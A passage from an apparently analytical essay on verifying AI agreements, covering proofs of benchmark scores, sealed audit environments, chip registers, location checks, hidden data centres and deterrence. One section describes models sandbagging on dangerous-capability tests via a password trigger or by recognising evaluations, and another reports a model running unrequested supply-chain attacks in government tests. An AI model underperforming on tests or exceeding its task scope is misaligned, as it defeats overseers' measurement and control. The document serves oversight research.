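| zkLLM, 2024 (figures from Xia and colleagues) | 13 billion | 13 minutes for a 2,048-token input | Yes |
| *zkLLMPoT*, 2026 | 13 billion | 131 seconds for a 512-token input | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 (figures from Solberg) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
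| FlashProve, 2026 (figures from Solberg) | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

The systems ran on different hardware with different security settings, and the zkLLMPoT time covers only some of the model's operations, so the rows show a trend but can't be used to rank the systems.

At FlashProve's speed, proving a model's answers to 100 short multiple-choice questions would take about a quarter of an hour on one chip. If the time grows with the number of weights used for each token, and A's model uses all of its trillion weights, proving the answers would take about 16 hours on one chip, or ten minutes on a hundred. Nobody has published a proof for a model that large, and memory might become the limit before speed does. Still, computing time no longer looks like the main obstacle to proving scores on this sort of test.

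Long tests can exceed the lengths at which these proof systems have been measured. A model that tries to break into a computer network may write hundreds of thousands of tokens, but FlashProve has been measured on stretches of 1,024 and Sable on stretches of up to 16,384. The model also reacts to a simulated network in such a test, and a proof of the model's arithmetic doesn't show that the simulation worked properly. A would have to prove that as well or let someone watch.

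Sable wouldn't suit A yet because it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. He intends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

Like earlier proof systems, the two newest use whole-number arithmetic, so their proofs cover a slightly different model from the one a company would normally sell. In Solberg's tests on a 32-billion-weight model, the whole-number and original versions agreed on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's whole-number version disagreed with the original on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

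Test scores seem to change less than individual tokens. Two other models that Solberg converted stayed within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. A proved score of 10 would therefore reassure B, but if the proved score were 29, the version on sale might still exceed the limit. A and B could require a lower score from the whole-number version, say 27, or A could sell the version whose score it proved. Solberg's software for running such versions generated text at 79% of the speed of a comparable 8-bit model when handling 32 requests at a time.

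### When the questions are secret too

A zero-knowledge proof hides A's weights from B but not B's questions from A, because A has to run its model on them. Sealing the weights first prevents A from training the tested model on the questions, but A can train its next model on them, so B would need a new suite for each test. B may also have questions about biological weapons that it wouldn't want A's staff to read.

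A could instead run a test whose questions it keeps secret, publishing only their hash. South and colleagues point out that the result of such a test is uninformative on its own, because nobody else can tell whether the questions were hard.

Szabo's *The God Protocols* describes shared computations that could in theory keep both the questions and A's weights secret. But running A's model takes about two trillion operations per token, so this method is as impractical for running the model as for repeating its training. For now, a laboratory or a sealed chip has to hold both the questions and the weights, so this part of the promise is arbitrated.

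Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built and measured a version that uses a trusted execution environment. Their design has three stages:

1. If the model is too big, the environment compresses it by storing each weight with fewer digits. It signs the hashes of the full and compressed versions, so that others can see that one came from the other.
2. The developer and the auditor run the test much as A and B would on a sealed chip, but the marking program runs in an isolated compartment, so it can't tamper with the signing. The environment posts the signed result and hashes on a public log.
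3. Customers use the model inside another such environment, which refuses to start unless the weights match the audited hash. It signs each answer together with the customer's question and the audit result.

They tried the design on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The sealed environment was on Amazon's ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens a second. A graphics chip running the uncompressed model produced 202. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 in the sealed environment and $0.12 on the graphics chip, or about 48 times as much. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 comes from the same comparison without the sealed environment.)

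Most of the extra cost comes from using ordinary processors instead of a graphics chip. Sealing the environment multiplied the cost on those processors by only about 2.2. Schnabl and colleagues expect a total overhead of about fivefold with graphics chips that support sealed environments. On the hardware they used, a test needing ten million tokens would take one machine 63 days and cost $580, compared with 14 hours and $12 on the graphics chip.

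The compressed model also scored lower on a general knowledge test, at 51.4% against 58.9% for the uncompressed one. A gap of that size on a test of dangerous knowledge could put the compressed model below the threshold and the full model above it. The signed link between the two versions shows where the compressed one came from, but not that they are equally dangerous, so B should insist on a test of the full weights.

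B probably can't have a test with secret questions run in a sealed environment yet. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that current systems typically don't suit frontier models whose weights take up several terabytes, and the weights of A's model take up two. Until sealed environments can handle models of that size, A and B need a laboratory for these tests.

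### Whether customers get the system that A tested

If A publishes its weights, comparing hashes shows whether the released model is the one that was tested. If A only offers access over the internet, it might secretly serve customers a different model.

South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge individual answers. A replies immediately, keeps a record, and has to prove that the tested weights produced an answer only if a customer challenges it. B could buy a subscription under another name and challenge answers at random, just as it would sample A's training records.

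This leaves usable evidence only if A signs each question and answer together, as in the live check. A also has to record the random numbers the model used to choose its words, because even an honest A might otherwise be unable to reproduce the answers. A judge could then establish a substitution long afterwards, so the clause is adjudicated.

A laboratory that already holds the tested weights can use *TOPLOC*, a much less demanding method. It stores a fingerprint of the model's intermediate results for each answer, in 258 bytes per 32 tokens. In its developers' own tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. B can't use it directly, because checking a fingerprint requires the weights.

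The same weights can behave differently with a different hidden prompt or less time to reason, so *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) has the provider seal the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and word-choosing rule together. The proofs then check random samples of the arithmetic the chips did, rather than a whole-number version of it.

Song's sampling reduces the amount of proving, but at the default setting of 315 samples, a provider can leave out just under half of the computation behind each answer and still pass. That is strict enough to catch a provider that switches to a cheaper model, which is the design's purpose. B might want a limit of 10%, which needs 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving. The design is also very new work by one independent researcher, and a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took seven and a half minutes.

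The first version of FlashProve-Next leaves out the separate filter models that many companies use to screen questions and answers, which can matter more than anything else in the product. On 28 September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the filters for hacking requests switched off. In 29.2% of the simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target by corrupting something the target depends on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the scope of the test. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

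OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, so the Institute tested a different system from the one most customers use. Testing without filters is useful because a thief who stole the weights could run them without any. But 29.2% isn't an estimate of what happens when customers use the product, and a good score with the filters on would be weak evidence about the risk from stolen weights. A and B should agree to test both versions and seal each one separately. If the promise mentions only "final weights", A could remove the filters the day after the release without breaking it.

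Updates raise the same issue. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. A and B could simply agree that any change to a sealed component cancels the old score. That would burden a company that adjusts its product every week, so they might exempt small changes to prompts and filters, but A could then describe a large change as a small one.

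### What a valid score leaves open

South and colleagues write that a proof of this kind is only as useful as the evaluation itself. Part of the weakness is statistical. Suppose a model passes if fewer than 30% of its answers are dangerous. A model that would give dangerous answers to 35% of all possible questions should fail, but it has about a 12% chance of passing on a random set of 100 questions. If A may try again with new questions after each failure, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is almost half. With 1,000 questions, the chance of passing any one attempt falls below 0.1%. The suite should therefore be long, and the agreement should limit the number of attempts.

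A more serious possibility is that the model underperforms on the test. A could train it to give harmless answers to dangerous questions unless they contain a secret password. B's questions don't contain the password, so the model scores 5. A can produce a valid proof of that score because the model did give those answers, and a sealed chip would sign the same result. Schnabl and colleagues mention deliberate underperformance as a known problem for audits, but their design can't detect it.

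A model might also hold back without any such training if it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Models have improved considerably since early 2025, so the newest ones would probably score higher.

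Recognising a test isn't the same as cheating on it, and the study measured only recognition. But the two together could easily defeat A and B's line. Suppose a model would give dangerous answers to 60% of questions when it takes them to be real, but only 5% when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 70% of the questions as a test, its expected score is

0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 5 = 21.5

which is comfortably below 30.

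An evaluator with access to the weights can look for hidden abilities. It might train a copy briefly on similar tasks to see whether the score jumps, disguise the questions as ordinary requests, or compare the answers with the model's behaviour in real use. The evaluator has to judge what to try and when to stop. If it reports finding nothing after six weeks, that is useful evidence but not proof, because someone may later find a better method.

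For that reason, this clause can only be arbitrated, and B has to rely on the evaluator's competence as well as its honesty. If A sealed its training data, a panel of judges may later be able to check one part of the clause by opening the records and searching for examples that taught the model to respond to a password. But if the model simply turned out to be more capable than the agreed tests showed, A has kept its promise, and A and B chose a poor test.

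### Whether A acts on the result

If the model scores 34 and A sells it anyway, B can show a judge the signed score and the product, and the judge needs little more. This clause is therefore adjudicated when the release is public. A ruling could still help if A sells only access, because A can withdraw the model, which it couldn't do with published weights.

A might also change the promise before it becomes inconvenient. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic was free to rewrite its own pledge and did so openly, so there was no cheating for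 a protocol to detect.

A and B's promise is harder to rewrite because each made it to the other. They can sign a single text and agree that neither can amend it alone. If either may withdraw, it should have to give notice, perhaps six months, so that A can't withdraw as soon as it gets a bad test result.

The record of purely voluntary promises is mixed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score sixteen companies, based on their public disclosures, on eight commitments they had made, including one to have their models tested before release. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

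Because the study counted only public disclosures, a company that scored zero could have broken its promise or kept it without saying so. Companies have good reason to say little about security. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that companies broke their promises, but strong evidence that outsiders couldn't check whether they had kept them. Baker and colleagues cite more direct failures, including companies that fell short of commitments to invest in safety and others that published safety frameworks without firm commitments.

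### The seven clauses sorted

The table gives the strongest class that A and B could reach for each clause with the tools above, assuming A takes part in the test. If A skips the test, B can prove only that no valid score was on record when the model was released, so this kind of cheating falls in the adjudicated class.

| Clause | Strongest class | What supports it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
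| The agreed tests ran | Self-enforcing if A may see the questions, otherwise arbitrated | A zero-knowledge proof, or a laboratory or sealed chip that holds both secrets | Long tests with simulated networks are still too hard to prove |
| On these weights | The same | The hash A posted before B revealed the questions | A seals many variants and opens the luckiest |
| Before the release | Adjudicated | Signed hashes and questions that nobody could know earlier | A uses the model internally and calls it unreleased |
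| With this score | Self-enforcing if A may see the questions, otherwise arbitrated | A proof that covers the marking as well as the answers | The proof may cover a whole-number version of the model |
| The system on sale is the one A tested | Adjudicated | The hash of a published file, or signed answers that A must prove on demand | Filters, hidden prompts and updates change the system |
| The tests drew out what the model can do | Arbitrated, and only as a judgement | Skilled evaluators with access to the weights | The model recognises the test, or A trained it to hold back |
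| A acted on the result | Adjudicated for a public release, arbitrated for internal use | The signed score, the dated release and a text that neither side can amend alone | Nobody can recall published weights |

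## Chips and data centres that were never declared

A and B's seven clauses all concern a model that B knows about. If A trains another model on chips that B doesn't know exist, B has no hash to compare or score to question.

All three classes of protocol check only what a party does inside the protocol, so they can't establish that A carried out no other large run. A secret run needn't produce a message or a record, and a zero-knowledge proof can't cover it, because such a proof is always about particular data. Even if B searched a thousand buildings, it couldn't rule out a run in another one.

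### Counting chips instead of searching for runs

A register of chips would help solve this problem. A chip of A's kind does about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so a secret run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 8,000 of them for a year, or more for a shorter time. Those chips come from a few factories. If somebody registers every chip as it leaves the factory and tracks it until it is destroyed, A can't assemble a hidden cluster without registered chips going missing. B can then look for hidden runs by checking that every chip on the register is accounted for.

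Scher and Thiergart prefer this to looking for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 plants make the chips, while a search for buildings would mostly turn up data centres that have nothing to do with AI. Several small sites might also train one model together, and a site with 5,000 chips draws only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes.

I think the reply is about right for new chips, at least while the supply chain stays so narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. They argue that in the worst case, governments could halt production altogether.

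Verification is weakest for older chips. The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest. That would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for, and A would need less than 1% of those.

The register also has to list the right chips. It would miss a run that used gaming hardware, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis. Scher and Thiergart warn that verification will face major problems if developers learn to pool such hardware for large runs, and that trying to prevent this could intrude on the privacy of ordinary owners.

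### Registers and inspections

Scher and Thiergart think a register of chips' owners and locations could be ready in under a year. Owners would report each chip and each sale, inspectors would visit the declared sites, and cameras would monitor the chips between visits. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If a state has registered a million chips and 8,000 of them have gone to a hidden site, a request to see 375 chosen at random has a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing chips.

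The owner might say that the missing chip broke and was scrapped. Baker and colleagues therefore want the chain of custody to extend to the chip's destruction.

A missing chip is fairly good evidence for a judge, because A signed the entry that placed it in a particular building and the inspectors can testify that it wasn't there. If the inspectors find every registered chip, that shows only that the registered chips are where they should be. B still depends on the factories having registered every chip they made, so inspectors would have to watch production too.

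### Timing a chip's reply

Inspections are slow and intrusive, so several groups have proposed checking chips' locations remotely. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares the methods and finds those based on signal delay the most promising. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite navigation is a poor substitute because its signals are easy to fake and often don't reach the inside of a data centre.

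A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its private key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the time t for the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose A says that a chip is 200 km from the landmark, and the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 600 km away. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes an engineer who puts the speed of internet signals at about two thirds of the speed of light, which would bring the distance down to 400 km, but only the 600 km is a physical limit. A chip 3,000 km away couldn't have replied in under 20 milliseconds.

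Each landmark therefore places the chip within a disk on the map, and several landmarks together place it where their disks overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes the result as an alibi. A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove that it has moved, because the network may have been busy or the signal may have taken a roundabout route.

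In a variant that Petrie and colleagues describe, the owner doesn't have to reveal the chip's exact location. The chip times the signals itself and reports only that it is somewhere it is allowed to be.

All this assumes that the reply comes from the right chip. If A extracted the private key, another machine could reply in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by the quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

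A third developer, C, could check the chip's signature, but the landmark's clock measures the delay, so C has to trust whoever runs the landmark unless rivals run several of them and their measurements agree. A chip that is switched off or was never registered doesn't reply, so location checks can keep a register accurate but can't find the chips missing from it.

The United States may soon require something like this for exports. The Chip Security Act, a bill against the smuggling of AI chips to China, would require chip makers to track their advanced chips abroad. The current draft would let them do so through inspections, company attestations or timed signals. In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to that association, but Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says the company's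 representatives told him privately that it could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

Nvidia later said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). Late in 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress still had to pass (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

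The bill's text rules out any requirement for a kill switch, according to *The Chip Security Act* by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill. The bill would therefore let the verifier locate chips but, unlike the weekly licences, would not give anyone the power to stop them. Only the American government would receive the results, but A and B would each need them, and for every maker's chips.

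### What shows from outside

If some chips escaped the register, B can look for the building that houses them. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how large a site has to be before somebody is likely to notice it. Their July 2026 paper divides the control of AI hardware into three problems: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, stopping new chips from going astray, and finding hidden sites. They examine whether each problem remains solvable as the forbidden amount of compute gets smaller. They expect the first two to remain solvable, though at growing cost, because inspectors can deal with known chips one at a time, but finding hidden sites gets much harder.

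| Size in H100 chips | Power | What shows from outside | Prospects if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Hard to distinguish |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Nothing distinctive |

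Electricity records, like satellite pictures, are more useful for finding large data centres than small ones. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a utility, but smelters, cryptocurrency miners and other data centres produce similar loads. A load of 100 kilowatts does not stand out among millions of commercial customers. The records also belong to utilities in A's country, which may not share them with B, whereas B can take satellite pictures without A's permission.

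Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think sites near the upper end would be hard to hide.

The figure of 10,000 in the table is less certain than it looks, because it rests on one open-source study. In that study, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, which is what A and B would worry about most.

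Even so, A or B could break the promise about compute in a year with 8,000 chips, which would draw about 8 megawatts, just under the size that satellites reliably reveal. A violation of the year-long pause at 10^24 FLOP would be far harder to detect, since about 80 chips could exceed that limit. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. At the rate that Scher and Thiergart cite, it falls to a third each year, so a model that takes 8,000 chips today would take about 900 in two years. A and B would have to keep lowering their threshold to cover the same danger, and each reduction would make a violation harder to detect.

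A satellite picture is easy to share. C can buy one of the same place and confirm that a building with cooling towers stands there, but cannot tell from it what the machines inside are doing.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers because they don't expect any single method to be reliable enough. Each layer, if complete, would cover all four claims that B has to check, including the accuracy of A's declarations and the absence of hidden data centres.

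| Layer | How it checks declared chips | How it deals with undeclared ones | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign a log of what they ran | Chips refuse forbidden work wherever they are | Present chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Traffic has to match the declared work | Chain of custody from the factory, or sealed servers that refuse forbidden work | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware |
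| Power and other physical sensors | Readings and repeated samples have to match the declarations | The same as for network taps | Imprecise, and the methods are unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report false declarations | Staff report secret sites | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Accounts have to agree with one another | The same people may give away a secret site | Some people lie well |
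| National intelligence | Agents, intercepted messages and computer espionage | The same, even without A's cooperation | Outsiders can't easily verify the findings |

Baker and colleagues class satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites as supplements to the six layers, because a determined state could evade them even if B used them well. They are still useful because evading them may involve more people and so make A easier to detect through the six layers.

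Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent. That is fair for declared chips, but less so for hidden ones, where all three technical layers rely on somebody having tracked the chips from the factory or fitted them with locks. They concede part of this, noting that locks on chips help only after someone has found the factories and perhaps the older clusters. If each layer had a 30% chance of exposing a hidden cluster, six independent layers would expose it 88% of the time. If the three technical layers always succeeded or failed together, the figure would be 76%.

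### People who know

The other three layers depend on people, and a large project involves many. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors credited in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini, and these figures exclude most of the people who build and maintain data centres. If 200 people know about A's secret cluster and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 30 people, the chance is 26%. Real chances aren't independent, because A would choose people it trusted.

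A whistleblower programme can raise those odds. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers regularly meet staff in person, and that staff see some of their employer's declarations so they can recognise a lie. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, recommends copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

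A panel can question a whistleblower and examine any documents they bring. But the whistleblower may hold a grudge or want the reward, so their testimony alone is weaker evidence than a record that A signed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for interviews by letting inspectors question a facility's staff. Interviews mostly produce leads, such as conflicting accounts from two engineers of where they spent the summer. Scher would also support research into lie detection, arguing that even a weak signal could show where to look next. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detectors because governments could easily abuse them.

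### Why intelligence convinces only its owner

A spy in A's laboratory or an intercepted call about a second cluster could convince B but not C, the judge. B can't explain how it intercepted the call without letting A stop the leak. Even if B handed it over, C couldn't tell whether B had forged the recording, because A never signed it.

Evidence of undeclared chips or data centres is often an analyst's inference from several facts, such as a delivery, a job advertisement and a remark at a conference, rather than a single recording that can be shown to others. None of these facts means much without the analyst's experience of similar cases.

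Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller states could rely on the self-interest of larger ones, since the United States and China would watch each other closely. This gives C some reason to think that a large violation would be noticed, but it doesn't help C decide whether a particular accusation is true.

A secret tip is more useful to B for choosing where inspectors go. If they find 8,000 unregistered chips, nobody has to believe B's source. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies this way. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets a member demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, with no right of refusal. Scher notes that no state has yet used this power. If the inspectors find nothing, C can't tell whether B was wrong or the inspection came too late.

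### Promises that need few chips

Some commitments cover work too small to appear in any register. Governments that want to halt the development of more capable AI might restrict research into better training methods as well as large training runs, since better methods reduce the compute a run needs. Scher asks how governments could verify such a restriction, and leaves open which research it should cover.

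Scher cites a finding that developers could have produced about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10^21 FLOP. A's declared cluster can do that much computation in 100 seconds. Accounting for the hours at declared sites would never detect so small an amount, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips in the world.

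Secret research can still leave evidence. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want to test its ideas on a big cluster. Inspectors could review the code for every training run on monitored clusters and look for methods that nobody had published before the ban. They would miss the research itself but could catch A using the results, unless A also had a large secret cluster.

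Of the 28 measures in Scher's catalogue, he considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective against secret projects. The number of people to watch is manageable, probably tens of thousands worldwide. For known AI companies, he favours automated code reviews and also lists resident auditors, like those the United States has kept at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Both are arbitrated checks. Two cheaper measures would leave evidence for a judge: a signed ledger of the company's code, and regular statements by at least five employees from different divisions that no forbidden research is under way, though Scher thinks a highly competent cheat would sign the statements anyway.

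Verification authorities could also test new models for improvements that the permitted compute and methods don't explain. An unexpected gain would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a breach, because nobody can reliably predict how capable a model should be.

Several of these measures could also do harm. As Scher acknowledges, a government could silence critics by using software that reports what researchers type, or a power to search their homes and computers.

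Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI systems become able to do most AI research. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any researchers, so far fewer people could tell B about the cluster.

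## False alarms, disputes and whether detection deters

Even if B finds A's secret cluster, an adjudicated protocol can only establish that A has already cheated. The protocol protects B only if A expects to lose so much from exposure that it never cheats.

### Cheats who want to stay hidden

Cryptographers traditionally planned for two kinds of dishonest party. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) describes a "semi-honest" party as one that follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives, and a "malicious" party as one that can break the protocol in any way. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell added a third kind, the covert adversary. It can also break the protocol in any way, but the honest party only has to catch it with some agreed probability, such as 50% or 90%. This lower standard makes sense if the adversary badly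 wants to avoid being caught.

Cankaya thinks the covert model suits an AI agreement between rival states, even in the worst case. An open attacker can keep trying, whereas a covert one fails as soon as the other side notices anything. If state A cheats every month and state B has a 10% chance of noticing each time, B has a 72% chance of noticing within a year. However, Cankaya points out that A could rehearse its attack on a replica of the equipment. A method that always works on the replica will probably work every month on the real system, so B wouldn't get twelve independent chances.

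B also has to convince other people. In 2012 Asharov and Orlandi introduced covert security with public verifiability, in which a party that catches a cheater gets a certificate of cheating that anyone can check. The certificate reveals nothing about honest parties' private data, though the definition doesn't guarantee the same protection for the cheater.

*MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) applies the idea to sealed records. Its scheme must work when everyone is honest, hide the sealed value from B, and expose a cheating A with probability p. It must also prevent B from producing a certificate against an honest A, which is called "defamation freeness".

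A can avoid a certificate by refusing to sign. This is acceptable in the paper's setting because a party that refuses to sign can't get a valid result from the shared computation either. But in training, A's chips produce the model whether or not A signs the week's records. A's sealed records are also weaker evidence for B than a certificate would be, because a judge still needs A's data to establish that a segment is false.

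Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a substantive violation, as inspectors do in nuclear non-proliferation. The agreement could also make refusal a procedural violation. B could then prove a violation by showing that A refused, without working out what A was hiding.

### How likely does detection have to be?

Let p be the probability that B catches A, G what A gains by cheating successfully, and L what A loses if B catches it. On average, cheating brings A

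(1 − p)G − pL

If keeping the promise brings A nothing extra, cheating doesn't pay when pL > (1 − p)G, which is the same as

p > G/(G + L)

For G = 10 and L = 100, p has to exceed 10/110, or about 9%. That seems easy to achieve, because eight random checks of A's records gave B a 95% chance of catching a secret run disguised as other work.

But the formula assumes that A gets nothing if B catches it. In the example of the year-long pause, B discovered A's secret run on day 87 and A still had its unfinished weights. If A keeps the whole gain, cheating brings it G − pL on average, so p has to exceed G/L. With L fixed at 100, the two cases diverge quickly:

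| A's gain (G) | Detection needed if exposure cancels the gain | Detection needed if A keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 10% |
| 50 | 33% | 50% |
| 100 | 50% | Even certain detection only makes A break even |
| 1,000 | 91% | No probability is high enough |

A government might fall in the bottom row if it believed the forbidden model would give it a decisive lead over its rivals. It also wouldn't stay covert for long, because it could stop hiding once it was far enough ahead. Better detection would still give B more time to respond, but B couldn't rely on it to deter such a government.

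A might not even have to cheat. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft, a retired State Department official, gives the example of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. It prohibits nuclear explosions but not preparations for one, so a state may prepare in order to withdraw and test quickly. Ifft adds that evidence of preparations isn't a legitimate reason to request an inspection. Under A and B's promise about compute, A could similarly buy chips and collect data for years without breaking any rule.

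The loss L is uncertain too, because someone has to impose it. In 2003 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported North Korea's non-compliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. When Ifft wrote in 2005, neither had taken any action. He also mentions the "very mild treatment" of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who sold nuclear equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Ifft attributes this reluctance partly to the difficulty of finding a response that doesn't make matters worse.

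If A expects only a one in five chance that anyone will act on a finding against it, it will count a penalty of 100 as 20. The probability of detection needed to deter A from cheating for a gain of 10 then rises from 9% to 33%, even if exposure cancels the gain. B may therefore gain more from making the penalty credible than from adding another layer of sensors.

All of these numbers also have to be A's own estimates. If B has a spy in A's laboratory, B may have a high chance of catching A, but A doesn't know that and may cheat anyway. Open tests of the verification system would deter A more than secret intelligence would, but they would also show A the system's weaknesses.

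### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose 1% of the parties being checked are cheating, and the check flags 95% of the cheats and 5% of the honest parties. Out of 10,000 parties, it flags 95 of the 100 cheats and 495 of the 9,900 honest parties. Only about 16% of the 590 flagged parties are cheating.

With just two developers, the 1% is how likely B thought it was, before the check, that A was cheating. Developers who start with different estimates can honestly disagree after the same flag, even if they all reason correctly. If B had put the chance at 20%, the flag should raise it to 83%, while a third developer, C, who started at 1%, should still think that A is probably innocent.

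Repeating the check helps if the errors are independent. About 78% of the parties that fail twice are cheats, and about 99% of those that fail three times. But requiring three failures lets 14% of cheats escape detection, because they pass at least one of the checks. Repetition helps much less if the false alarm has a lasting cause. For example, an honest A will fail every time if the checkers used the wrong software version.

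False alarms also weaken deterrence. If an honest A has a probability f of being punished by mistake, it expects to lose fL even when it keeps its promise. Cheating then fails to pay only when

(p − f)L > (1 − p)G

If f is 5%, and G and L are again 10 and 100, p has to exceed about 14%. If B makes 300 checks and punishes A for even one mismatch, then at the error rate measured for OVIG, an honest A would have a 73% chance of failing at least one check, and p would have to exceed 75%. An honest developer might also refuse to join an agreement under which it would probably be punished within a year.

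When checking for a large violation, B can avoid most false alarms by requiring several mismatches before raising the alarm. Suppose 1% of A's records fail a check for innocent reasons. To hide a run of 10^26 FLOP among a year's records, A would have to falsify nearly a third of them. B could check 30 at random and raise the alarm only if at least three failed. An honest A would trigger the alarm about 0.3% of the time, and a cheating A about 99.9% of the time, provided that false records always fail.

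This rule assumes that innocent failures are independent, but a faulty software update could break hundreds of records at once. The rule also can't catch small violations. Cankaya thinks that limits on total compute reveal too little, and that the hardest violation to detect is the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose. A could plan a cyberattack in a few thousand tokens, so a single mismatch might be the only trace.

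### Accident or cheating?

A failed check doesn't show what caused the failure, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. The cause could be an attempt to cheat, a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in a chip's memory, or checking software that misjudged an unusual case. A can cheat and blame the equipment if B accepts every excuse, but the agreement will soon collapse if B treats every fault as cheating.

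Governments have both raised false alarms and missed real violations. Ifft recalls that during the Cold War some people mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites. But when anthrax escaped from an illegal facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some people in the West believed them.

Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common and what causes them. The two sides should also agree on a procedure that reveals more at each stage and ends with a finding of either error or malice. He leaves the details open and asks what the field could learn from nuclear, chemical and biological arms control. For a mismatch in A's training records, one such procedure might be:

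1. **Repeat the check.** Within a day, different machines in the sealed room repeat the same segment. A discloses nothing new.
2. **Ask A to explain.** Within a week, A supplies the chip's fault log and exact software settings. Engineers see whether the failure matches one that the earlier tests produced.
3. **Look more widely.** If it doesn't, A opens the neighbouring records to a small technical panel, which also compares them with power readings and other evidence that the suspected fault couldn't have affected.
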